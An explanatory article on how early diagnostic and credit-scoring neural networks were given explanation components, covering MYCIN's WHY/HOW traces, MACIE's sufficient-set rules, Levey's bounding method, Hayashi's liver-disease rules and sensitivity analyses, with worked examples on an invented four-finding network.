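# Explanation facilities in early neural-network expert systems

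## Why diagnostic neural networks were given explanation components

An explanation facility is the part of a decision system that gives users the reasons for a conclusion. From the late 1980s into the 2000s, researchers built such facilities for small neural networks that diagnosed patients or assessed insurance applicants. These networks take in facts about a person, such as symptoms or test results, and return a class, such as "disease" or "no disease". Some facilities named the facts behind a decision. Others produced if-then rules, retrieved similar past cases, or warned that a case was unlike anything in the training data. The idea came from expert systems, an older technology whose conclusions had been comparatively easy to explain.

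### Explanation in MYCIN

An expert system is a program that applies the knowledge of human specialists to problems in their field. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules from experts. One was roughly "if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*." The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the conditions, if definitely true, support the conclusion. A separate component, the rule interpreter, worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules whose conclusions concerned identity, made their conditions into new goals, and prompted the physician for facts that no rule could supply.

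Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how the program explained its reasoning. During a consultation, it built a history tree in which each node recorded a goal, the rules tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded or which condition had failed. The rules used only 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could print any rule as a sentence. When a user typed WHY, the program moved one step up the tree and showed the goal that the requested fact would serve and the rule that connected them. HOW moved down the tree to show the rules or answers that had established a fact.

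In a sample consultation, MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen) and then prints Rule 037: if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. When the physician types WHY again, the program prints the next goal up, which is to determine the organism's identity, and the rule that leads to it. The physician can also type HOW to see the basis for a finding. For the oxygen finding, the program cites Rule 027 and its certainty factors. For the stain, it prints that the physician supplied the result in answer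 to question 11.

Everything in MYCIN's replies corresponded to something the program did, but the replies were narrow. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, called them an accurate description of a portion of the program's reasoning, and noted that a user who wanted the overall scheme had to call up every rule involved. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, add that a long chain of rules seldom makes a coherent argument.

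William Clancey found a deeper gap when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His article *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, discusses the rule that a doctor should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and discolours the permanent teeth, but the rule states only the age and the prohibition. MYCIN could therefore cite the rule but not justify it. Similarly, MYCIN sometimes asked one question before another only because of the order in which somebody had typed in the rules.

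Clancey found that physicians, too, often could not say why a rule they followed was correct. A full justification also has no natural end. Justifying the tetracycline rule, for example, leads to chemical bonding within a few steps. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies listeners when it connects to concepts they already have. For most people, discoloured teeth are enough to explain the tetracycline rule. This requirement turned out to be very hard for neural networks to meet.

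### From rules to weighted sums

Extracting rules from experts was slow, a problem known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, and during the 1980s attention moved to methods that work from data, including neural networks. Dybowski, in *Neural Computation in Medicine*, reports that over 400 papers on neural networks in medicine were published in 1998.

The most common type was the multilayer perceptron (MLP). It is a formula with adjustable numbers. The input units hold the facts of the case, coded as 0 or 1 or as measurements. Between inputs and output sits at least one layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through the sigmoid function:

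s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For instance, s(0) is 0.5, s(3) is 0.953 and s(−3) is 0.047. The result is the hidden unit's activation. The output unit then repeats the procedure with the hidden activations in place of the inputs. For d inputs and m hidden units the whole network is

y = s( v₀ + Σⱼ vⱼ · s( w₀ⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · xᵢ ) )

where i runs over the inputs, j over the hidden units, the w's are the weights and biases of the hidden layer, and the v's are those of the output unit.

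The hidden layer makes the formula both useful and hard to interpret. Dybowski and Gant (2001) point out in *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks* that a network without one has the same form as logistic regression, a standard statistical method in which a single coefficient summarises the effect of each input. Such a network can only separate two classes with a flat boundary. Hidden units allow curved and broken boundaries, but a single coefficient can then no longer summarise each input's effect.

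Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training starts from labelled cases, for example patient records with a known diagnosis t, where t is 1 for disease and 0 for its absence. For each case the training program computes the output y and a penalty for its distance from t. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives the usual penalty for classification, called cross-entropy:

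−[ t · ln(y) + (1 − t) · ln(1 − y) ]

For a patient who has the disease, the penalty is 0.05 if the output is 0.95, and 3.0 if the output is 0.05. An algorithm called backpropagation works from the output back towards the inputs and calculates how the penalty would change with each weight. The program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over the cases many times. The penalty depends only on the answers, so it does not favour hidden units that stand for something a doctor would recognise.

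### A network with four findings

An invented network shows what this means for explanation. It has four yes/no findings, A, B, C and D, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and two hidden units:

H1 = s(2A + 2B − 3)

H2 = s(2C + 2D − 3)

output = s(6·H1 + 6·H2 − 3)

An output above 0.5 means "disease". Take a patient with findings A and C only. The first hidden unit is s(2 + 0 − 3) = s(−1) = 0.269, and the second is the same. The output is s(6 × 0.269 + 6 × 0.269 − 3) = s(0.23) = 0.557, so the conclusion is "disease", by a small margin. Sixteen combinations of findings are possible, and the symmetry of the weights reduces them to six kinds:

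| Findings present | Combinations | Hidden activations | Output | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.047 and 0.047 | 0.081 | no disease |
| Any one | 4 | 0.269 and 0.047 | 0.249 | no disease |
| A and B, or C and D | 2 | 0.731 and 0.047 | 0.842 | disease |
| One from each pair | 4 | 0.269 and 0.269 | 0.557 | disease |
| Any three | 4 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.953 | disease |
| All four | 1 | 0.731 and 0.731 | 0.997 | disease |

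The conclusion is "disease" exactly when at least two findings are present.

Suppose a doctor uses MYCIN's method to question the network about the patient with A and C. If the doctor asks HOW the output came to 0.557, the answer is that both hidden units stood at 0.269, and the output unit weighted each by 6 and subtracted 3. If the doctor then asks HOW H1 came to 0.269, the answer is that A was 1, B was 0, the weights were 2 and 2, and the bias was −3. This trace is correct and complete, which is more than MYCIN could offer, but it is useless to a doctor because H1 is a name for a sum, not a concept from microbiology like "Enterobacteriaceae". Treating the hidden units as on/off switches does not help either, because both are well below one half in this patient and the network still concludes "disease".

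The weights do not summarize how much each finding affects the output. Finding A has a weight of 2 for every patient, but adding it raises the output from 0.249 to 0.842 for a patient who has only B, and from 0.953 to 0.997 for a patient who has the other three findings.

Networks trained on real data are worse in this respect. Craven notes that typical ones have hundreds or thousands of weights, that the effect of one input may depend on the values of others, and that a medically meaningful feature may exist only as a pattern across many hidden units, each of which also takes part in other patterns. One early attempt to interpret such patterns used NETtalk, a network with 80 hidden units that converted English text into speech. Corbett-Clark (1998) reports in *Explanation from Neural Networks* that about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input, and that a plot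 of the activations was uninformative. Grouping the average activations by similarity separated vowels from consonants, which gave some insight into the task but did not explain any particular output.

### Reasons for wanting explanations

Wallis and Shortliffe had listed four functions of explanation in expert systems. Explanation lets builders examine the reasoning when errors arise during development, it assures users that the reasoning is logical, it may persuade them to accept unexpected advice, and it teaches. Papers on neural networks give similar purposes but emphasize some more than others.

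The most common reason given is clinical safety. Craven writes that users want to know how a system reaches its decisions, especially when it is in a position of trust, as in medical diagnosis. Lacave and Díez write that without an explanation, users of expert systems cannot reject wrong recommendations and are reluctant to follow correct ones. The MLP adds another hazard because, as Dybowski and Gant observe, it assigns every set of input values to some class. A patient unlike anyone in the training data, or one whose record contains a typing error, therefore gets a diagnosis in the same form as any other patient.

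A second reason is that a person affected by a decision may be entitled to an explanation of it. Corbett-Clark gives the example of credit assessment, where a refused applicant "has the legal right to demand an explanation", but cites no statute. Such a right calls for a case explanation, an account of one decision about one person, and a description of the whole network would not satisfy it. Craven likewise treats explaining individual classifications as a separate goal that may not require a full description of the network. Gallant's MACIE, a network-based expert system of the late 1980s, gave case explanations, as did Vaughn's later method for networks that dealt with back pain and life assurance.

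Developers could also use explanations to check whether a network was reliable. Towell and Shavlik (1991) argued that it is hard to be confident in the reliability of a network that cannot explain its decisions. Dybowski and Gant write that an explanation can reveal an error in the model if it contradicts known facts. For example, a network might diagnose most of its test patients correctly while relying on a finding that has no connection with the disease. Its accuracy on those patients would not reveal the problem, but a list of the findings it relied on might. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, went further and suggested that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some explanation capability.

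Some people thought a neural network could be acceptable without explanations, and Dybowski and Gant themselves presented the case for this view. People would generally approve of using a statistical model for prediction if it was a reasonable choice for the problem, extensive testing showed acceptable accuracy over a wide range of inputs, and somebody continued to monitor its performance. They asked why neural networks should be held to a different standard. This is a good argument about average performance, but it is less convincing for a refused applicant, who is asking about one decision, or for a patient who resembles none of the test cases.

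Developers could also avoid networks altogether by using a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests and is readable from the start. Craven replied that networks predict better on some problems, but the evidence on medical problems was mixed. Dybowski and Gant quote the medical informatics researcher Jeremy Wyatt's summary of StatLog, a European project that compared five neural methods with 19 statistical and decision-tree methods on 22 data sets. Traditional statistical methods came first on 15 sets, including all three medical ones, and a neural method came first on only one. The project's editors wrote that networks gave the best or nearly the best results in nearly all cases. These statements can both be true, but coming a close second is a weak reason to accept an opaque model when a readable one does as well. An explanation component made most sense where a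 network had already proved worth keeping.

### Faithfulness, fidelity and plausibility

An explanation can be good in several ways, and they do not always go together.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network computed. For the invented network's patient with A and C, the explanation "A and C together" is faithful, because removing either finding lowers the output to 0.249 and changes the conclusion. "Because of A" is not faithful, because A alone would have led to "no disease". MYCIN's replies were faithful almost by construction, because the program printed the rules it was using. A network has no such rules to print, so its explanation component must derive its statements in some other way, and their faithfulness has to be checked.

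Fidelity is a narrower measure, used for rules or other readable models derived from a network. It is the share of cases that the derived model and the network classify the same way. Craven and Shavlik used it to judge decision trees in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The rule "disease if A and B are both present, or C and D are" agrees with the invented network on 12 of the 16 combinations, a fidelity of 75 per cent. It disagrees on the four combinations with exactly one finding from each pair. The rule "disease if at least two findings are present" has a fidelity of 100 per cent.

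Fidelity measures agreement in answers, and two quite different calculations can give all the same answers. For example, the output of a single unit with no hidden layer, s(A + B + C + D − 1.5), also exceeds 0.5 exactly when two or more findings are present. This unit reproduces every conclusion of the invented network, but it gives the same output for a patient with A and B as for one with A and C, whereas the network gives 0.842 and 0.557. Corbett-Clark made a related objection to most of the methods available in 1998. Because these methods did not guarantee any fixed relationship between the rules and the network, Corbett-Clark regarded them as new learning algorithms based on a network, and said they could not be said to explain the original network.

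Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation agrees with what a human expert would say. Clancey gives an example of a plausible explanation that is false. Medical students had long learned to picture "bacteria eating glucose", which helped them remember that a low glucose level in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited this picture, but it still sounds right, and the rule it supports is still useful.

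Some researchers deliberately aimed for plausible explanations. Lacave and Díez describe the "reconstructive" explanations of Wick and Thompson, whose REX program constructed its explanation of an expert system's result separately from the reasoning that produced the result. Wick and Thompson argued that human experts also leave out steps they took and add arguments they didn't use, to make the solution clear. This may be an advantage for teaching, but it is a risk when looking for faults. If a doctor regards A as the classic sign of the disease, "because of A" will sound convincing for the patient with A and C, even though the network would have reached the opposite conclusion from A alone. The four functions of explanation that Wallis and Shortliffe listed include persuasion, which needs only a plausible explanation, and finding errors, which needs a faithful one.

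## Finding a set of inputs that is enough for the conclusion

MYCIN could print a rule in reply to WHY because the rule was already in its knowledge base. In the mid-1980s Stephen Gallant, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, built an expert system called MACIE (Matrix Controlled Inference Engine), whose knowledge base was a neural network trained on examples. MACIE stored no if-then rules, but it printed them to justify its conclusions, which Gallant (1987) found amusing in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*.

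The method depends on sufficient sets, which are sets of input values that fix the network's conclusion whatever the other inputs are. If a doctor has entered five facts about a patient and two of them settle the diagnosis, those two can serve as the IF part of a rule.

Alpaslan and Tolun (1994), in *connectionist expert system*, quote Gallant's 1988 account of the finished package, in which one program trained the network and a separate inference engine ran the consultation. Gallant had tried it on many artificial problems and on several medical and economic ones.

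### How MACIE reaches a conclusion early

MACIE codes a fact as +1 if it is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if it is unknown. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as in an MLP, but with integer weights and no sigmoid. The unit counts as true if the sum is positive and false if it is negative.

Users often lack some of the facts, so the engine needs a way to determine when it has enough. Gallant's 1985 patent application, *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, gives a test that uses two numbers. K is the constant plus the weighted sum of the known inputs. U is the sum of the absolute values of the weights on the unknown inputs, which is the most those inputs could move the total in either direction. If the absolute value of K is greater than U, the unknown inputs cannot change the sign of the total, and the engine draws its conclusion.

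The patent illustrates this with a medical problem that Gallant calls fictional. One of its units stands for a disease named "inflamed plethorus":

total = 2 · fever − 2 · overweight + 2 · high white cell count

If the doctor knows only that the patient has a fever, K is 2 and U is 4. The total could be anywhere from −2 to 6, so the engine cannot conclude anything. If the white cell count is also high, K rises to 4 and U falls to 2. The total is then at least 2, so the patient has inflamed plethorus whether or not they are overweight.

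A settled unit can be an input to other units, so the engine goes through the network repeatedly until a pass settles nothing new. If it still has no answer, it picks the goal that leans most strongly towards true or false and finds the unknown input with the largest weight in that goal's sum. If the user can supply that input, the engine prompts for it. If the input is another unit, the engine repeats the search on that unit's inputs. This resembles MYCIN's backward search from a goal, but it uses weights instead of rules.

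Some problems have several possible answers of which exactly one is right. The goal with the highest total then wins, and only the differences between totals matter. Gallant's 1987 paper gives a small example with three goals and three inputs, in which the user has said that V2 is true and the other inputs are unknown:

| Goal | Constant | Weight of V1 | Weight of V2 | Weight of V3 | Total so far |
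|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 leads G2 by 7. V1 has a weight of 3 for G3 and 2 for G2, so it can change this lead by only 1. V3 has weights of −4 and −5, so it can also change the lead by only 1. Together they can reduce the lead to 5 at worst, so the engine rules out G2.

G1 can still win because it trails G3 by only 3 and V3 can change that gap by 9, so the engine prompts the user for V3. If V3 is true, the totals become 6 for G1 and 0 for G3, and G1 wins. If V3 is false, they become −4 and 8, and G3 wins. V1 can change the gap by only 1 in either case, so the user never has to supply it.

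### Turning the conclusion into a rule

To explain a conclusion, the program has to choose among the known facts. In a later patent application, *A neural network with expert system functionality* (1992), Curt Levey of the San Diego company HNC wrote that the conditions in a MACIE rule make a larger positive contribution to the conclusion than the conditions it leaves out.

Gallant's medical demonstration, on "acute theoretical diseases of the sarcophagus", shows what such rules look like. Gallant made up the diseases and the drugs. The demonstration has six symptoms, including swollen feet, red ears and hair loss. It also has two diseases, supercilliosis and namastosis, and three treatments. The training data cover eight of the 64 possible combinations of symptoms. The demonstration is therefore evidence about how the method works but not about whether it would help a doctor.

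Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas, in *An Efficient Hybrid Rule Based Inference Engine with Explanation Capability*, trained a related system of their own on Gallant's cases and published its weights, so it is possible to check one of its explanations by hand. Their unit for supercilliosis is:

total = −0.4 + 3.6 · hair loss + 3.6 · swollen feet − 0.8 · red ears

The example patient has hair loss but neither swollen feet nor red ears. The total is −0.4 + 3.6 − 3.6 + 0.8 = 0.4, which is barely enough to conclude that the patient has supercilliosis. To explain this conclusion, the program starts with the known conditions that favoured it, then drops the weakest ones if the conclusion holds without them. It prints that a patient with hair loss and without red ears has supercilliosis.

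This rule passes Gallant's test. Its two conditions bring the total to 4.0, and the state of the patient's feet can subtract at most 3.6, so the rule holds for every patient the network could be given. But it leaves out the strongest evidence against the diagnosis, that this patient's feet are not swollen, and does not show that the decision was close. A doctor who reads it may assume that the rest of the record supports the diagnosis.

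The same thing could happen in Gallant's 1987 fault-diagnosis example, an imaginary factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons. Its eight gauges give wrong readings between 5 and 25 per cent of the time. On simulated cases the network scored about 810 out of 1,000, compared with 513 for always choosing the most common answer. Gallant notes that the network diagnoses a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges read normal, provided the other readings fit the pattern. A rule for that diagnosis that lists only supporting facts would mention neither hydrogen gauge. The rule would accurately reflect the network, but an engineer might well find it implausible.

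Early stopping saved some questions. Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas ran Gallant's method on the 56 combinations of symptoms that were not in the training data, starting each time with nothing known. It needed 231 answers in total, slightly more than four of the six symptoms per case, while their own system needed 202.

### When a condition has no name

In the sarcophagus problem, the choice of treatment depends on the disease, so the program can print one rule that leads from symptoms to a disease and another that leads from the disease to a treatment, much as MYCIN did. This works because Gallant decided in advance which units would stand for diseases and supplied their correct values during training.

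Hidden units in an ordinary network have no such names, and Levey points out that MACIE's rules could include their states as conditions. A user might then read "if hidden unit 3 is true and the patient has hair loss, then supercilliosis". A second rule can list the inputs that made hidden unit 3 true. Both rules can be correct, but a doctor has no way to judge the first. Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas add that each intermediate unit gives users more rules to read, which they expect to be confusing.

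One solution is to replace the hidden unit with the inputs that fix its value. The combined rule is still sufficient, but it can be longer than necessary, because the conclusion might have held even if the hidden unit's value had changed. Sometimes there is no hidden unit to replace, as in the invented network, where neither hidden unit is "on" for the patient with A and C, yet the conclusion is "disease". An explanation of this case has to follow the effect of the inputs through the hidden layer to the output.

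### Hayashi's rules for liver disease

Yoichi Hayashi, a computer scientist who also worked with Gallant, applied the bounding idea to real patient data in about 1990. *A Neural Expert System with Automated Extraction of Fuzzy If-Then Rules* used the records of 536 patients at a university-affiliated hospital. Each record held the patient's sex and the results of nine biochemical tests. The task was to distinguish alcoholic liver damage, primary hepatoma (a liver cancer), cirrhosis and gallstones.

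"Fuzzy" here means that a finding can hold to a degree. Three input units represent each test result. The lowest grade of abnormality switches on the first unit, the next grade switches on two, and the highest switches on all three. If nobody has done the test, all three are 0. The hidden units have fixed random weights between −10 and +10, so they cannot stand for anything medical. Training adjusts only the weights into the four output units, which also receive the inputs directly.

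To find a rule, Hayashi's program picks one disease, sets one test result to some grade and leaves everything else unknown. It applies Gallant's test to each hidden unit and then to the output. An unsettled hidden unit counts as unknown, so its weight goes into U. If the output is unsettled, the program finds the unsettled connection into it with the largest weight. If that connection comes from an input, the program sets that test to the grade that pushes the output further in the direction it already leans. If it comes from a hidden unit, the program goes back one layer and sets the input with the largest weight into that unit. Once the output is settled, the chosen test results become the IF part of the rule. The IF part therefore contains only things a doctor can measure, even though the calculation went through random hidden units.

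The program then adds a phrase such as "Very Very True" or "Possibly True" to show how strongly the output unit supported the conclusion. It also labels each condition according to its effect, for example as "Very Important" or "Moderately Important". MACIE's rules had no such grades. Hayashi's rules also start from hypothetical test results rather than a particular patient, so they describe the network in general.

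The network correctly diagnosed 75.5 per cent of 163 new patients. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, correctly diagnosed 65.0 per cent, or 17 fewer patients. The network scored 100 per cent on the training patients, so it had partly memorised them. (Hayashi gives the number of training patients as 373 in one place and 345 in another.) The program extracted 48 rules, of which 12 confirmed a disease and 36 excluded one. A selection of 12 rules, four confirming and eight excluding, had an accuracy of 87.7 per cent.

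That last figure is hard to interpret. It is higher than the network's own score on new patients, but Hayashi does not say which patients it refers to. It also measures agreement with the physicians' diagnoses, not fidelity to the network. A rule from the bounding test, read strictly, cannot contradict the output unit it came from. But Hayashi applied the rules with a reasoning method that uses the importance labels, and the bounding test does not guarantee that this method's conclusions match the network's.

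### Extending the method to sigmoid networks

Gallant and Hayashi worked with units that could only be true, false or unknown. Levey objected that backpropagation, the most popular training method, cannot train such units, and extended the bounding argument to units with continuous values.

Levey's program calculates each unit's lowest and highest possible values. To find a hidden unit's lowest total, it sets unknown inputs with positive weights to their minimum and those with negative weights to their maximum. It does the reverse to find the highest total. Because the sigmoid is increasing, applying it to these two totals gives the limits of the hidden unit's activation. The program then repeats the calculation for the output unit. If the whole output range lies on one side of the threshold, the unknown inputs cannot change the conclusion.

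In the invented network, suppose a doctor knows that A and C are present but knows nothing about B and D. Each hidden unit's value then lies between 0.269 and 0.731, and the output lies between 0.557 and 0.997. The output is always above 0.5, so A and C are a sufficient set for "disease". This conclusion doesn't require treating either hidden unit as on or off.

When the program reports that a conclusion is final, it is right, but it may miss some final conclusions. If an unknown input feeds two hidden units with opposite effects, the program uses the worst case for each, although the input cannot be high and low at once. Levey's test for several classes has a similar weakness because it compares the lowest possible value of the leading class with the highest possible value of each rival. In Gallant's three-goal example, with only V2 known, G3 could be as low as −3 and G2 as high as 4, so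 Levey's test would not rule out G2, although Gallant's comparison of differences does.

To find a sufficient set, the program treats each known input in turn as unknown and records how much this weakens the bound. It then discards inputs, starting with the one that matters least, and stops just before the conclusion would no longer hold. Levey called the remaining inputs the "minimal premises".

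Levey demonstrated this on a network for personal loans with 13 inputs and three hidden units. One applicant's record had two missing values, but the other eleven were enough for a final decision to approve. The program could drop only one of the eleven, the length of time the applicant had been in the credit file, so the minimal premises contained the other ten. This explanation is correct but barely shorter than the applicant's record. The output was not far above the threshold, which limited how many inputs the program could drop. The bounds also allow unknown inputs to take any combination of values within their assumed ranges, including combinations that no real applicant would have, and ruling these out takes more conditions.

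With only the eight values from the applicant's credit report, the network's output still favoured approval, but the missing values could have changed the decision. No set of known facts is then sufficient for the conclusion, so this kind of explanation is not available.

### Several correct explanations for one patient

For a patient with A, B and C but not D, the invented network outputs 0.953 and concludes "disease". A and B are a sufficient set, because the output is at least 0.842 whatever the other findings are. A and C are also sufficient, with a minimum output of 0.557, and so are B and C. No single finding is sufficient, since one finding alone gives only 0.249. The patient therefore has three sufficient sets of two findings each.

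Levey's procedure would choose A and B. If either A or B becomes unknown, the lowest possible output falls from 0.953 to 0.557. If C becomes unknown, it falls only to 0.842, and if D becomes unknown, it doesn't change. The procedure would discard D, then C, and then stop, because B alone is not enough.

"Disease, because A and B are present" is true, and A and B are a reasonable choice because they guarantee a higher output than the other pairs. But the explanation leaves out the other pairs that are enough, so a doctor could easily infer that C played no part. If the laboratory then withdrew the result for B, the explanation would no longer apply, but the diagnosis would stand because A and C are also enough. For a patient with all four findings, there are six such pairs. A program could list every set, though this would make the explanation longer, or at least tell the user that others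 exist.

For a patient with A only, the conclusion is "no disease", and the only sufficient set is the absence of B, C and D. Leaving out any one of these would allow a second finding, and two findings are enough for "disease".

### The same idea in current research

Researchers still work on explanations of this kind, now called "sufficient reasons" or "abductive explanations". *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a sufficient explanation of a network's decision as a subset S of the inputs whose values guarantee the same class under any permitted change to the other inputs. The explanation is minimal if removing any one input from S makes it insufficient. Logicians call a minimal sufficient set of conditions a prime implicant.

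*Explaining, Fast and Slow* lets the inputs outside the explanation vary only within a chosen distance of their actual values, whereas MACIE allowed an unknown fact to be either true or false. A smaller distance makes short explanations easier to find, but they then guarantee the conclusion over a smaller range of input values.

Programs called verifiers do the checking. They can prove that no permitted change alters the class. Finding a minimal set takes many such checks. A simple procedure tests the inputs one at a time and keeps an input in the set only if freeing it could change the conclusion. The order of testing can determine which minimal set the program finds. For the patient with A, B and C, testing A first leaves B and C, while testing C first leaves A and B.

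Exact checking takes a great deal of computation for large networks. *FAME* (2026) therefore uses abstract interpretation, which, like Levey's bounds, carries ranges of possible values through the network instead of exact values. Both methods can leave unnecessary inputs in the explanation when the ranges are loose. *FAME* adds a way to measure the largest possible gap between such an explanation and a truly minimal one. It produced explanations for a ResNet, a deep image-recognition network, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection, where exact methods are impractical.

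## Changing one input at a time

A sufficient set lists facts that settle a conclusion, but it does not measure how much each fact contributed. To measure that, a program can experiment on the network. It changes one input, runs the network again and records how far the output moves:

effect of input i = f(x) − f(x with input i changed)

Here x is the patient's record and f is the network's output. Researchers call this method perturbation or sensitivity analysis. It can be used without knowing the weights or hidden units, and for yes/no inputs it takes only one extra run per input.

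For the patient with A, B and C in the invented network, removing either A or B lowers the output from 0.953 to 0.557, and removing C lowers it to 0.842. These numbers match those from Levey's procedure, but that procedure would report only A and B, while changing one input at a time also shows a doctor that C made some difference. None of the three removals changes the class, though, so a doctor who wants to know what the diagnosis depended on learns only that it did not depend on any one finding.

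### Relation factors for headache symptoms

Saito and Nakano (1988), in *Medical diagnostic expert system based on PDP model*, used this approach on a network they had trained on 300 patients to diagnose headaches. ("PDP" stands for parallel distributed processing, a common name for neural networks at the time.) Kimura, Matsumura and colleagues (1985), in *RHINOS*, had already built a rule-based program for diagnosing headaches from the knowledge of a medical authority, and its diagnoses matched a specialist's for 82 per cent of 60 patients. The rules in RHINOS stated the links between symptoms and diseases, but Saito and Nakano had to measure such links in their network, and they called the results relation factors.

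Corbett-Clark describes two ways of calculating a symptom's effect on the output. The program can start with every symptom off and switch on just one, or it can change that symptom in every patient's record and average the effects. The two results may differ considerably. In the invented network, switching on A alone raises the output by 0.17, from 0.081 to 0.249. If all combinations of the other findings are equally common, A raises the output by 0.29 on average.

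The relation factors agreed with those that doctors used. This is evidence that the network's general behaviour was medically plausible, but a factor that matches medical opinion can still be badly wrong for an individual patient. The average of 0.29 for A, for example, covers individual effects from 0.04 to 0.59.

Saito and Nakano used a related search to find if-then rules. The program changed inputs one after another and kept combinations of symptoms that produced a given diagnosis. It considered only combinations that made medical sense. Corbett-Clark notes that the rules were guaranteed to give the same class as the network, although the search did not go deep enough to find them all. Even so, it produced 443 rules for muscle-contraction headache, while Corbett-Clark suggests that a reader can be expected to follow about a dozen at most.

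### Two-peaked effects in a heart-attack network

William Baxt, an emergency physician, examined the individual effects as well as their average. He trained a network to recognise heart attacks in patients with pain in the front of the chest, and published analyses of its decisions from 1992 onwards. The network in Baxt (1993), *A neural network trained to identify the presence of myocardial infarction*, used 20 clinical facts about each patient. Baxt changed single inputs in 706 patient records, recorded each change in the output, and looked at how the effects of each input were distributed.

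In a purely linear model, switching a yes/no input has the same effect in every patient, so a histogram of the effects has a single peak. Baxt's histograms had two peaks for 8 of the 20 inputs, which means the same finding affected the network's output very differently in different patients.

These differences seemed to help the network. Baxt trained a linear network on the same inputs and data, and it made 21 errors on 350 test patients, compared with 9 for the nonlinear network. The gap is only 12 patients, but it is consistent with combinations of findings carrying useful information.

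In a follow-up article, Baxt (1994) went back to the records behind the two peaks and found that the values of the other inputs determined which peak a patient fell into. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on another. The output sigmoid alone could have produced part of it, because changing a single input has little effect on an output that is already close to 0 or 1. The two peaks therefore do not prove that the hidden units had picked out medically meaningful combinations of inputs.

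Several of the relationships contradicted what doctors believed about the signs of a heart attack. Corbett-Clark quotes Baxt's comment that they "often do not appear to make a great deal of clinical sense". Baxt argued that they must still contribute a lot to the network's performance, since it was so accurate. This does not follow, since a network can be accurate because of most of the relationships it has learned and in spite of a few others. Finding out whether a strange relationship helps would require testing a network without it.

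Some of the relationships might also have been due to chance in which patients were sampled. *Bootstrapping Confidence Intervals for Clinical Input Variable Effects* (Baxt and White, 1995) addressed this uncertainty with bootstrapping, which repeats an analysis on many random resamples of the data. If an input's effect varies widely between resamples, a doctor should not rely on it much.

Corbett-Clark concluded that sensitivity analysis gives insight into a network's solution but does not explain why the network put a particular case in a particular class. This criticism applies to the histograms, which describe hundreds of patients at once, but less to the underlying measurements, since a program could print the 20 effects for a single patient. Vaughn's later method also ranked the inputs behind a single decision, but it used the hidden units to do so.

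### Correlated inputs in insurance data

In *Neural Networks Demystified* (2001), the actuary Louise Francis used a version of sensitivity analysis that measures errors. The program replaces one input with its mean or median in every record, reruns the trained network without retraining it, and calculates the average squared error. The more the error grows, the more the network relied on that input. The calculation needs the true outcomes, so it describes the network's behaviour on a data set and does not explain a single decision.

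Francis simulated 5,000 car-insurance claims and trained a network on 4,000 of them to predict the size of a claim. Because the data were simulated, Francis knew what had affected the claims. The inputs included the age of the car, the age of the driver, six measures of inflation and a column of random numbers labelled "Bogus". The age of the car had the highest sensitivity, at 9.0, followed by the age of the driver at 5.3. The highest score among the inflation measures was 0.5, and four of the six scored 0.0, the same as Bogus.

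Francis removed Bogus but kept all six inflation measures. The measures rose and fell together, so when the program froze one, the other five still supplied nearly the same information. Francis also knew that a model of claims over six years needed some measure of inflation. The scores alone could not distinguish a useful input with close substitutes from a useless one.

A later experiment supported this decision. Francis varied all six inflation measures together in the final, somewhat smaller network and held everything else constant. The predicted claims rose by about 40 per cent over the six years, close to the 42 per cent that results from compounding the simulation's inflation rate of about 6 per cent a year. Inflation strongly affected the predictions, but the effect was visible only when the inputs changed together.

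Changing one input worked well when no other input was a close substitute for it. Halfway through the simulated period, a change in the law reduced claims by 20 per cent. When Francis varied only the input for the new law, the network's estimate of the reduction was about 22 per cent.

The scores also depend on the particular network. In a simpler example about workers' compensation, Francis used three inflation measures with correlations of at least 0.9. The network's sensitivities were 33.1 per cent for medical inflation, 23.6 per cent for benefit levels and 6.0 per cent for wages. Factor analysis, a statistical method that combines correlated variables into an index, gave wages much more weight than benefit levels. Francis warned that a different random starting point or number of hidden units could produce different sensitivities. When inputs are nearly interchangeable, training can produce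 many different sets of weights that predict about equally well.

### When each finding looks unimportant

The same problem can arise for a single patient, even if the findings are uncorrelated in the population. When all four findings are present, the invented network's output is 0.997. Removing any one finding lowers the output only to 0.953. A doctor who sees four effects of 0.044 could conclude that none of the findings mattered, although together they raise the output from 0.081 to 0.997.

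For the patient with all four findings, removing any one leaves the diagnosis unchanged, because the other three are more than enough to support it. The explanation therefore makes every finding seem unimportant. The patient with only A and C is close to the threshold, so removing either finding changes the class. The method is thus least informative for the clearest cases.

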